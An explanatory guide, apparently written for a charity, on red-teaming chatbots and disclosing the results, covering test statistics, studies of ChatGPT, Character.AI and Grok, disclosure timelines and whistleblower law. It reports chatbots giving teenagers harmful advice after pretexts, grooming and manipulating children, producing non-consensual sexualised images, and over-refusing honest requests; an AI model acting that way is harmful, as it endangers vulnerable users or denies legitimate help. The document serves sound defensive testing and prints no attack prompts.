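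A result with no failures also needs careful interpretation. If the charity gets no harmful answers in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20. The shortcut for estimating this upper limit, called the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of runs. If the 300 runs were 30 scenarios repeated ten times, with the same correlation as before, the rate could be nearly 4%. The charity can fairly say that it found no failures in 300 attempts, but not that the chatbot is safe.

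The charity handles the control requests the same way. Suppose the chatbot refuses 10 of 200 honest adverts in March. When the charity repeats the test after an update, harmful answers have fallen from 12 to 2, but the chatbot now refuses 70 of the honest adverts. A developer could truthfully announce the drop in harmful answers, and only the control requests would reveal the rise in refusals of honest adverts.

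These intervals don't account for scenarios that nobody thought of. A failure rate of 6% applies only to requests like the charity's, made to that version of the product in that week.

### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), the earlier of CCDH's two studies of ChatGPT, is a good test of this procedure because it describes its methods in unusual detail. The researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one with suicidal thoughts, one with an eating disorder and one who wanted to try alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each, opened free accounts with the teenagers' ages and recorded conversations of up to two hours. They then sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times.

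ChatGPT gave harmful advice to the first and third teenagers listed within two minutes, and to the second within 20. When it refused, it often changed its answer after being told that the request was for a friend or a presentation. In the API test, 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) were harmful. Nearly half of the harmful answers ended by offering something further, such as a more personalised plan.

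CCDH did much of what the charity should do. It recorded the model (GPT-4o) and the temperature, published all its prompts, and counted warnings separately. A second researcher checked the ratings and a third helped settle disagreements. This is weaker than having two people rate the responses independently, because a checker who can see the first rating may be inclined to accept it. The study also had no harmless control prompts, so it can't show whether a stricter ChatGPT would have refused teenagers who needed help.

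The 53% figure is less precise than a sample of 1,200 answers would normally give. According to CCDH, 24 of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful answer through the API, so the other 36 must have produced one almost nine times out of ten. Because repeated answers to the same prompt were so alike, the 1,200 answers contain about as much information as 80 independent ones at most, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 64%. If all the answers had been independent, it would have been 50% to 56%.

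The API tests also don't quite measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to 13-year-olds, because API requests don't come from an account with a child's birthday. Only one of the prompts gave an age, though others mentioned school or parents. In the recorded conversations, where the accounts had the teenagers' ages, 45 of the 60 prompts led to harmful answers, compared with 36 through the API. CCDH suspected that hidden instructions in the app made ChatGPT more compliant, but the researchers also pressed it after refusals in the app, which could explain the difference just as well.

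Some of the prompts may have been contrived, since they asked bluntly for things that few teenagers would put so plainly. Others were ordinary questions about health or drugs that a pupil might ask for homework. This mixture makes the overall percentage hard to interpret, and separate results for each kind of prompt would be more informative. CCDH also campaigns for regulation, and its report describes the failures as deliberate design features. The test measured only answers, so it can't support a claim about what OpenAI intended. CCDH's bias seems to affect its commentary more than its counts, which readers can check against the published prompts.

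OpenAI replied that it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, according to Global News. In 2025 the researchers had found no effective parental controls. By the time CCDH tested ChatGPT again in late 2026, parents could link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts. Nobody has shown that the first study caused the change. The share of harmful answers fell from 53% in 2025 to 41% in 2026, but this does not establish that ChatGPT improved, because the second study used different prompts and ran them in the app. To measure progress, CCDH would have to run the original 60 prompts on the current model using the original method.

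### Character.AI and five invented children

Character.AI is a website where users create chatbots with personalities and other people talk to them. In 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested it with accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes how adult researchers chose ten chatbots for each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions and somewhat related to the child's interests. They talked to each chatbot for 15 minutes and told it the child's age within the first five minutes. They then talked to 26 of the 50 chatbots for another 30 to 60 minutes.

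In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful responses. Grooming and sexual exploitation accounted for 296, emotional manipulation for 173, violence and self-harm for 98, mental health risks for 58, and racism and hate speech for 44. All the grooming came from chatbots playing adults. The researchers also noticed that they felt some compulsion to chat longer than they had planned.

The groups summarised this as one harmful interaction every five minutes, which is memorable but hard to use. They counted each harmful response separately, so a single bad conversation could add dozens to the count, and they didn't give the total number of responses. The researchers also dropped 24 chatbots because their conversation was too dull or repetitive. This is realistic, since children would probably stop using those chatbots too, but it raises the number of harmful responses per hour. In some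 conversations the researchers introduced sensitive subjects themselves. Because the groups published the full transcripts, another team could count the responses, separate the conversations and calculate a proper rate.

The study is much better evidence that the problem existed than of how often it occurred. Popular chatbots flirted with a child even though both the account and the chat gave the user's age, so a company can hardly call the problem contrived. A single such conversation would justify action, whatever the rate. The groups wanted under-18s off the platform, which probably influenced what they looked for but doesn't change the transcripts.

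Character.AI said that users had created two of the celebrity chatbots in the study and that it had removed them, according to Mashable. This did not address the testers' wider finding of similar behaviour across many characters. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, as Fortune (2025) reported. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the change as in force from 25 November. The ban is the clearest example of a company doing what outside testers had asked, but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so the test deserves only part of the credit.

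### Other tests, and a gap on trafficking

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbots that play therapists and found that their safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Two of the chatbots eventually supported a user who wanted to come off antidepressants and supplied personalised plans for doing so. A charity that sends only one message per test would miss this kind of failure, so it should include some scenarios in which a victim reveals her situation over 20 or 30 messages, and count each conversation as one run.

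Testing several products with the same scenarios helps to answer developers who say that a failure is unavoidable. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* reports a test in which eight of ten major chatbots were willing to help plan an attack, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused. Their refusals make that claim harder for the other developers to defend, but testers would need control requests to find out whether Claude and My AI also refuse novelists and historians.

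UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, has worked on gender-based violence with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises red-teaming exercises. The CI Global's *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI* summarises an earlier report on how the speed and scale of fake images, audio, text and video could affect such violence. The two organisations later ran exercises that informed a playbook, in which UNESCO (2025) presents red teaming as something people without technical training can do. The playbook is a good starting point for a charity that has never run a session. Such exercises are better at revealing forms of abuse than at measuring how often they occur, so a charity could use one to find scenarios and then test the best of them with the procedure above.

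Anti-trafficking organisations have warned about chatbots, but published tests by them are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest work, Modern Slavery PEC's *Utilising AI technology to improve modern slavery survivor support*, addressed a different question, involving survivors as users of a support app. The charity in the example would therefore have no earlier results to compare with its own. It should publish enough about its method for a second charity to repeat the test, even if it shares the prompts only privately.

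### Grok and the sexualised images of early 2026

In all these studies, the testers wrote the requests. Outsiders had a rare chance to measure what real users asked for and received with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, Musk's social media platform, users could reply to a photograph and tell Grok's account to alter it. Grok then posted the result publicly.

From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest soared on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

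#### Three counts of the same images

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published the first count on 5 January. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covered more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, most of whom appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Google's Gemini model.

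The *New York Times* used data from a company that collects posts on X. The newspaper ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual images, and reporters checked a selection themselves. At least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. From this, CCDH estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok had made were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of just over 23,000.

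CCDH's estimate of three million is higher than the newspaper's 1.8 million because the two groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, covered two more days, and counted anyone in revealing clothing, including swimwear, whereas the newspaper deliberately made a conservative estimate. Sampling error explains little of the difference. With a random sample of 20,000, the margin of error on CCDH's total is only about 30,000 images, while the choice of definition changes the total by more than a million. Sampling error matters more for the estimate of images of children, which is based on just 101 pictures and has an interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

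CCDH also acknowledged that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users were altering pictures of themselves, as Musk had. The estimate of three million therefore covers all sexualised images, and it is unknown how many were non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

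The usual objections are weak in this case. The prompts were not contrived, because X's own users wrote them, and the counts appeared within weeks, while the product was still in use. CCDH had an obvious reason to dislike X, which was still suing it, but AI Forensics and a newspaper reached broadly similar conclusions with separate methods. A weakness of all three analyses is that they relied on AI models to classify at least some of the images.

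#### Did the restrictions work?

X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. About a week later it announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics repeated its measurement and reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that by 13 and 14 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Because the same group measured the same thing both times, the drop is good evidence that Grok's public output had changed.

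The problem had partly moved to Grok's own app and website, where images are private. These could still make pictures far more explicit than those from Grok's account on X, including full nudity. Conger and colleagues noticed that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

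Outsiders can't count private images, so they have to test the private tool by requesting them. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters did this with Grok after X announced its restrictions. They submitted photographs of clothed colleagues and friends, and often told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. According to TechStory, the reporters had described the person as vulnerable, for example as a survivor of abuse, in 31 of those 45 cases.

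Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts (67%) in a second round, down from 82%. With so few attempts, the drop could be due to chance rather than better safeguards at xAI. The comparison with other products is more convincing, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused similar requests, according to dev.ua. An English charity could not lawfully repeat this test without official authorisation.

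xAI replied to Reuters with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies." It had called the episode an isolated lapse, which is hard to reconcile with millions of images. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

#### What regulators did with the numbers

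Outsiders needed only days to measure a risk posed by Grok. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, a week after the first count. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service mentioned Grok.

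Outsiders could count Grok's pictures only because Grok posted them publicly. Nobody outside OpenAI could count how many deceptive job adverts ChatGPT writes in a week. Even on X, outsiders depend on access that the company can restrict. Marsh, head of technology research at AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the organisation's research into such images.

The numbers also changed as people repeated them. CCDH had estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children, using a definition that included swimwear. Vergnolle's article reported this as at least 23,000 images of CSAM, although the figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and the law would not treat every image in the sample as CSAM. A charity can make such mistakes less likely by putting the definition and the interval in the same sentence as the number.

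## Reporting findings and getting them fixed

Once the charity knows how often a chatbot writes deceptive job adverts, it has to get somebody to fix the problem. People who find flaws in software usually follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the company, set a deadline, wait for a fix and then publish.

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. For example, a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, though it may wait for a fix due within the next 14 days.

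For over a decade before they set deadlines, Project Zero's researchers let companies choose when flaws were made public. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. With deadlines, companies fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, according to figures that Google Project Zero (2019) updated in July 2025. A small charity shouldn't expect the same success, because Project Zero has Google's name behind it and acknowledges that some companies prioritize its reports over other people's.

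### Why AI flaws are harder to fix

A developer can't stop a chatbot from writing deceptive adverts by correcting a few lines of code, as a software company often can with a bug. The developer can retrain the model, change its hidden instructions or add a filter, but any of these might miss some wordings or block honest recruiters. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A charity can reasonably expect a first response within weeks, even if a thorough fix takes longer. Unlike software companies that must wait for users to install a fix, developers can update a hosted chatbot for everyone at once. They can't do this with open-weight models, because old copies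 stay in use.

Several companies' systems may share the same flaw. A request that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may work on others, and many firms build products on models they didn't make. If a flaw affects both a model's developer and every company that uses its API, it isn't clear whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this problem at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a central body that would forward each report to every organisation that had signed up for news about that model.

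People also disagree about whether a harmful answer is a flaw, whereas Project Zero and software companies rarely disagree about how serious a flaw is. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and finds that developers listen but dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. When the policies mentioned harmful or insecure output, they excluded it 12 times and accepted it ten times. The travel company Skyscanner described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". A charity can expect similar arguments, especially about answers to victims, because even survivors may disagree about the right advice.

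### What to put in the report

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the failure. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts while designing FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws. Developers told them they need the model's name and version, how the tester reached it (through the website, the API or another company's product) and the tester's location, since different laws may apply. The report should describe both the answer the charity expected and the one it got. It should rate the harm to one person separately from the harm to society, because a problem that looks minor in one conversation can be serious across millions.

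The charity should also say when it plans to publish its findings. Recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined included a question about disclosure.

To avoid teaching misuse, the charity can keep the prompts out of the main report. If the product shows an identifier for each conversation, the charity can send the identifiers so the developer can find the conversations in its own logs. Otherwise, it can send the prompts in an encrypted file to a named member of staff. For reports involving CSAM, child-safety experts advised Longpre and colleagues that the evidence should go only to an authority such as NCMEC or the IWF, and that a separate report should name the affected model without including the material.

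Here is a sample report about Fernway, an invented chatbot, in the version that the charity would publish.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Fernway writes deceptive hotel job adverts in Romanian that it usually refuses to write in English. |
| System | Fernway 3, free web version, UK accounts, memory off, 7–11 September 2026 |
| Test | 40 scenarios, each run five times in each language. Two people rated every answer by the attached rule. |
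| Result | Harmful answers in 62 of 200 Romanian runs (31%, interval 22% to 41%) and 8 of 200 English runs (4%, interval 1.5% to 10%) |
| Honest requests | Fernway refused 6 of 200 requests for honest adverts in Romanian. |
| Expected answer | Refuse when the user admits that the job doesn't exist. Question any plan to hold recruits' passports. |
| Possible harm | Severe for anyone who answers such an advert. The number of people affected is unknown. |
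| Known real cases | None |
| Prompts and answers | Withheld. The developer has the wording of 20 scenarios. |
| Dates | Sent to the developer on 21 September 2026, for publication on 5 November |
| Developer's reply | Printed in full below |

The last entry follows the practice of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find flaws work with the companies responsible. CERT/CC publishes companies' statements even when they disagree with its assessment. Publishing the reply is fair to the developer and helps readers judge a dispute about what counts as harmful.

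### Where to send it

Red teamers should normally report a flaw to the developer first, because nobody else can change the model, but the right address can be hard to find. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies they studied had no public channel for reporting flaws. Where a channel exists, it may cover only security. OpenAI has a separate form for reports of harmful answers, and Anthropic has a separate email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons and received no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

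A bounty is worth considering only if its rules cover the finding and let the charity publish. The charity should report a success rate for each scenario as well as an average, because a bounty may set a minimum rate. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent only if they work at least half the time. An advert scenario that works one time in 20 would fail such a test, even though a trafficker could repeat the request until it worked.

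CERT/CC can help when several companies share a flaw or when one won't reply. It can also pass on a report without naming the charity if the charity fears retaliation. But it mainly handles security flaws and can decline a case, so it may not take one about job adverts. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI can now send reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and contact other affected companies if warranted. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and requires only six answers. But *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledged that when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A charity can still use it to produce a well-organised report and send that itself.

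Incident databases keep a public record but don't get anything fixed. The AI Incident Database mostly collects events that have appeared in the news, and it accepts anonymous reports. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts user-submitted flaws, including ethical ones, so it suits test results better. Longpre and colleagues found no process at either for passing reports to the companies concerned.

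A regulator can investigate and impose penalties, but only under the laws it enforces. In the EU, a user of a service covered by the Digital Services Act can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country and has a right to updates on the complaint. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk systems, but this duty doesn't give a charity anywhere to send its findings.

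| Channel | Does it accept harms other than security flaws? | Must anyone reply? | What is known of response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety inbox or feedback form | Usually | No, unless the company has promised to | Very little, and some reports get only an automated reply |
| Developer's public bounty | Sometimes | Only if its rules promise a reply | Promises vary, and OpenAI's safety bounty announcement gives none |
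| CERT/CC | Rarely | No, and it may decline the case | It normally publishes the cases it takes after 45 days |
| Incident database | Yes | No | Little, and a listing doesn't oblige the developer to act |
| Regulator | Yes, if its laws cover them | It depends on the country | Ofcom opened its Grok investigation within a week of the first count, but it was still open nine months later |
| Press | Yes | No | X restricted Grok's image tool three days after the first count became public |

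Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the company policies that mentioned AI made commitments about responding to reports, compared with 31% of those that didn't. Some companies promised a reply within 90 days and others only "as soon as possible". Nobody seems to have measured how long developers actually take to fix harmful answers, so charities should record the date of every message and publish the delays.

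### When to publish

The charity may learn that people are already being hurt. Suppose a client brings in the advert she answered, and the recruiter's messages show that he wrote it with Fernway. Waiting 45 days would give the developer time to fix the chatbot, but the recruiter could recruit more women in the meantime.

The main reason to report privately first is that publishing can spread the method, since anybody can copy a prompt. Chatbots differ in this from conventional software, where Project Zero argues that revealing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because turning one into a working attack takes a lot of skill. A private report also lets the developer correct mistakes in the findings, such as a test that used an outdated version, before they damage the charity's reputation. And a developer who first hears of the problem from a journalist may be less willing to cooperate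 next time.

On the other hand, keeping a method secret doesn't protect anyone from a trafficker who already knows it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises ending the waiting period and publishing whatever guidance is available as soon as there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw. Project Zero cuts its deadline from 90 days to seven in such cases. Publicity can also prompt a company to act when it would otherwise do nothing.

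Much of this disagreement disappears if the charity separates the warning from the method. Jobseekers can be more careful if they know that a fluent advert in their own language may come from a chatbot, and they don't need to know what the trafficker typed. The charity could follow four rules:

1. If it knows of no real cases, it reports privately and publishes after 45 days. It allows another 14 days if the developer gives a date for the fix.
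2. If it has credible evidence of even one real case, it gives the developer seven days and sends a copy to a regulator on the first day.
3. If a warning would help people protect themselves without helping an abuser, it publishes the warning immediately and the full findings later.
4. If the developer refuses to act, it publishes at once and includes the developer's reasons.

Under all four rules, the prompts stay private until a retest shows they no longer work, and longer if they still work on other chatbots. Anyone in immediate danger needs the police or a support service straight away, whatever the charity decides about publication.

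The 45 days come from CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, under which CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability after that time even if no fix exists. Seven days is probably too short to retrain a model, but a developer can add a filter or switch off a feature in that time.

Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would begin revealing, within about a week of each report, which company had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. The charity could publish the same facts during its longer deadline, leaving out the language and type of request to avoid giving traffickers a hint.

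### Silence, narrow fixes and confidentiality

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. One report can't show how xAI treats others, but if evidence this serious gets no personal reply, a charity writing about job adverts should plan for not getting one either.

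Legal advice may partly explain why companies ignore reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a risk could help people who sue the developer. They don't show that any company has ignored a report for this reason. If a company does ignore a report, the charity's dated copy still proves that it sent the warning, which may matter in court.

CERT/CC considers a company unresponsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed publication date has passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, it waits until six weeks after the company's last reply. The charity can then send the company a copy and publish a few days later.

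#### Retesting after a fix

A developer may reply promptly and announce a fix but block only the wording it received. Grok's switch from bikinis to leotards was a similar case. Rerunning the original prompts wouldn't reveal such a narrow fix, because the developer has blocked those prompts.

The charity should therefore withhold the wording of some scenarios. Before reporting on Fernway, it divides its 40 scenarios at random into two groups of 20. It gives the developer the wording of one group and only a general description of the other. When the developer announces a fix, the charity runs both groups again in Romanian, along with the honest requests. The table shows two possible results.

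| | Before the fix | After a narrow fix | After a broad fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, wording shared with the developer | 32 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmful answers, wording held back | 30 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Honest adverts refused | 6 of 200 | 7 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

After the narrow fix, the developer could truthfully announce that failures on the reported prompts had fallen from 32 to 2. But there were 27 failures in the other group, so a trafficker who worded his request differently would hardly notice the fix. The difference between 2 and 27 is too large to be chance, even allowing for repeated runs of the same scenario.

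The developer could find the withheld prompts in its logs, since the charity typed them into the developer's chatbot, so the charity should add some new scenarios at each retest. The developer may object that withholding prompts delays a proper fix, but its staff should be able to write their own variations from the general description, and the charity can hand over the remaining prompts after the first retest. The charity should test again after each major update, because a new model may not keep the old one's fixes.

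#### Agreements that bury the result

Non-disclosure agreements for private bounties can prevent participants from publishing their findings even after a flaw is fixed. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic forbids participants from revealing even fixed flaws without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

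They suggest a reasonable compromise. The agreement would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers what they found. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

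No such programme covers trafficking, so the charity should use the ordinary safety address. It should state in its first email that the report isn't a bounty submission, that it has agreed to no confidentiality terms, and that it will publish on the date given. If the developer responds by offering a call under a non-disclosure agreement, the charity should ask the developer to send its questions in writing instead.

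## Whistleblower protection for testers and insiders

Whistleblower laws mainly stop employers from punishing their own staff for reporting wrongdoing or danger. They do little for most outside testers, because the developer doesn't employ them. A developer that dislikes a charity's report can still close the charity's accounts or threaten to sue, so outside testers need a safe harbor instead. Whistleblower laws matter much more to people who test for the developer, and those people may know things no outsider can find out, such as whether managers had seen a failure before release.

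Even employees find these laws hard to use. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court might also struggle to decide.

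### Five people with the same finding

Suppose five people each learn that Fernway, the invented chatbot from the sample report, writes deceptive hotel adverts in Romanian. One is a red teamer on the developer's staff, and another is a freelance red teamer whom the developer pays by the project. Two work for the charity, one testing an unreleased version under a confidentiality agreement with the developer and the other testing the public product. The fifth is a survivor who volunteers for the charity. All five want to warn a public authority.

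The staff red teamer has the best protection, though it varies by state. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish an employee for telling a supervisor or a public authority about something the employee reasonably believes is illegal. She would have to connect the adverts to a broken law. She might do so if the developer had advertised Fernway as safe from misuse by fraudsters when its own tests showed otherwise, because false advertising is illegal. If the developer sacked her, she could also claim that this violated public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks this older kind of claim gives AI employees in the state significant rights.

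According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, New York's labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and serious harm to one person can be enough. Employees usually have to try to tell their employer before going to a public authority.

The freelancer does the same work but has neither protection in California, where the general law covers only employees. A court might treat a freelancer who works full-time for one company as an employee, but he would have to persuade the court of that. New York's law also covers independent contractors. The difference affects many testers because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the leading developers often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations.

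The charity worker with the confidentiality agreement may know as much about the unreleased model as the freelancer, but her employer is the charity. California's general law would probably stop the charity from firing her for going to a regulator, which could matter if the developer were also a donor. The law wouldn't stop the developer from ending her access or suing her for breaking the agreement. Her colleague who tests the public product has no more protection against the developer, but she needs less because she never agreed to keep her findings secret.

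A survivor who tests as an unpaid volunteer has the least protection, since American employment laws generally don't cover volunteers. She may also need protection from the charity she works with. If she complains that it softened a report to please a donor, she could lose her place on the team, or her home if the charity provides her housing. Without waiting for a law, a charity can promise in writing that nobody will lose work, support or housing for raising a concern, and name someone outside management to hear complaints.

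#### The European exception

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers many more people than the American laws do. It protects employees, self-employed people, volunteers, trainees and those who work for a company's contractors or suppliers, provided they learned of the breach through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond to its substance within three months.

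The charity worker with the confidentiality agreement would probably qualify, and so would the survivor if she worked on the same project. Testers of the public product are in a weaker position. A lawyer could argue that they learned of the breach through their work for the charity, but the directive is meant to protect people who could be punished through that work, and closing a customer's account may not count as such punishment.

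A chatbot that writes false adverts doesn't necessarily breach the AI Act. An insider would have a stronger case for protection if the developer had given the European Commission false information about its tests. Each EU country has its own law to carry out the EU Whistleblower Directive, so testers need local legal advice.

The table shows who could claim protection. The federal bill is only a proposal.

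| | SB 53 (California) | California's general law | New York's general law | Proposed federal bill | EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red teamer | Yes, for catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Yes, for suspected illegality | Yes, for suspected illegality or public danger | Yes | Yes |
| Freelance red teamer | No | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
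| Charity worker under a confidentiality agreement | No | Probably, but only against the charity | No | Probably, but only against the charity | Probably |
| Charity worker testing the public product | No | Probably, but only against the charity | No | Probably, but only against the charity | Doubtful |
| Unpaid survivor volunteer | No | No | No | No | Probably, if she works under an agreement with the developer |

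### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Its main whistleblower rules apply to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A staff red teamer probably qualifies, although a court may have to decide how far the definition extends. Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies could probably still work out who had sent an anonymous report.

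These rules wouldn't help her with Fernway's adverts because of how the law defines a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model is likely enough to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision; or escape its developer's or user's control.

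Suppose traffickers used Fernway's adverts to lure 200 people to a scam centre, where guards seriously injured 60 of them. Sixty injuries is enough, but they probably happened on different days, so they might not count as a single incident. The larger problem is that a trafficker requested and posted the adverts, and Fernway did not act without supervision, escape anyone's control or help with a weapon. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, as job adverts are.

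An employee who reported an AI agent that found recruits and blackmailed them on its own would come closer to being protected, because the listed crimes include extortion but not trafficking. The employee would still have to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, but a false statement about trafficking wouldn't be a breach. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The charity could use this channel if an incident were serious enough, but doing so wouldn't protect it from retaliation.

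The penalties are also small. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold for large developers. A lawsuit by the employee might deter the company more, but Luskin complains that the law doesn't specify what damages the employee could win.

#### Why contractors are missing

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and even unpaid advisers who assessed the risks of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 1047, wrote SB 53 the following year. The final version of SB 53 protects only employees. Neither Luskin nor the Institute for Law & AI explains the change.

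SB 53's whistleblower rules may leave out contractors partly for technical reasons. The rules extend the California Labor Code, which mostly governs employees, so including contractors would have needed a special definition. But SB 1047 had one, so the drafters knew how to write it. Politics may have mattered more. SB 53 lost other demanding provisions, including a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis of its late amendments for the California Legislature. A narrower bill had a better chance of avoiding another veto, but there is no direct evidence that contractors were left out to secure the governor's signature.

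### The federal bill

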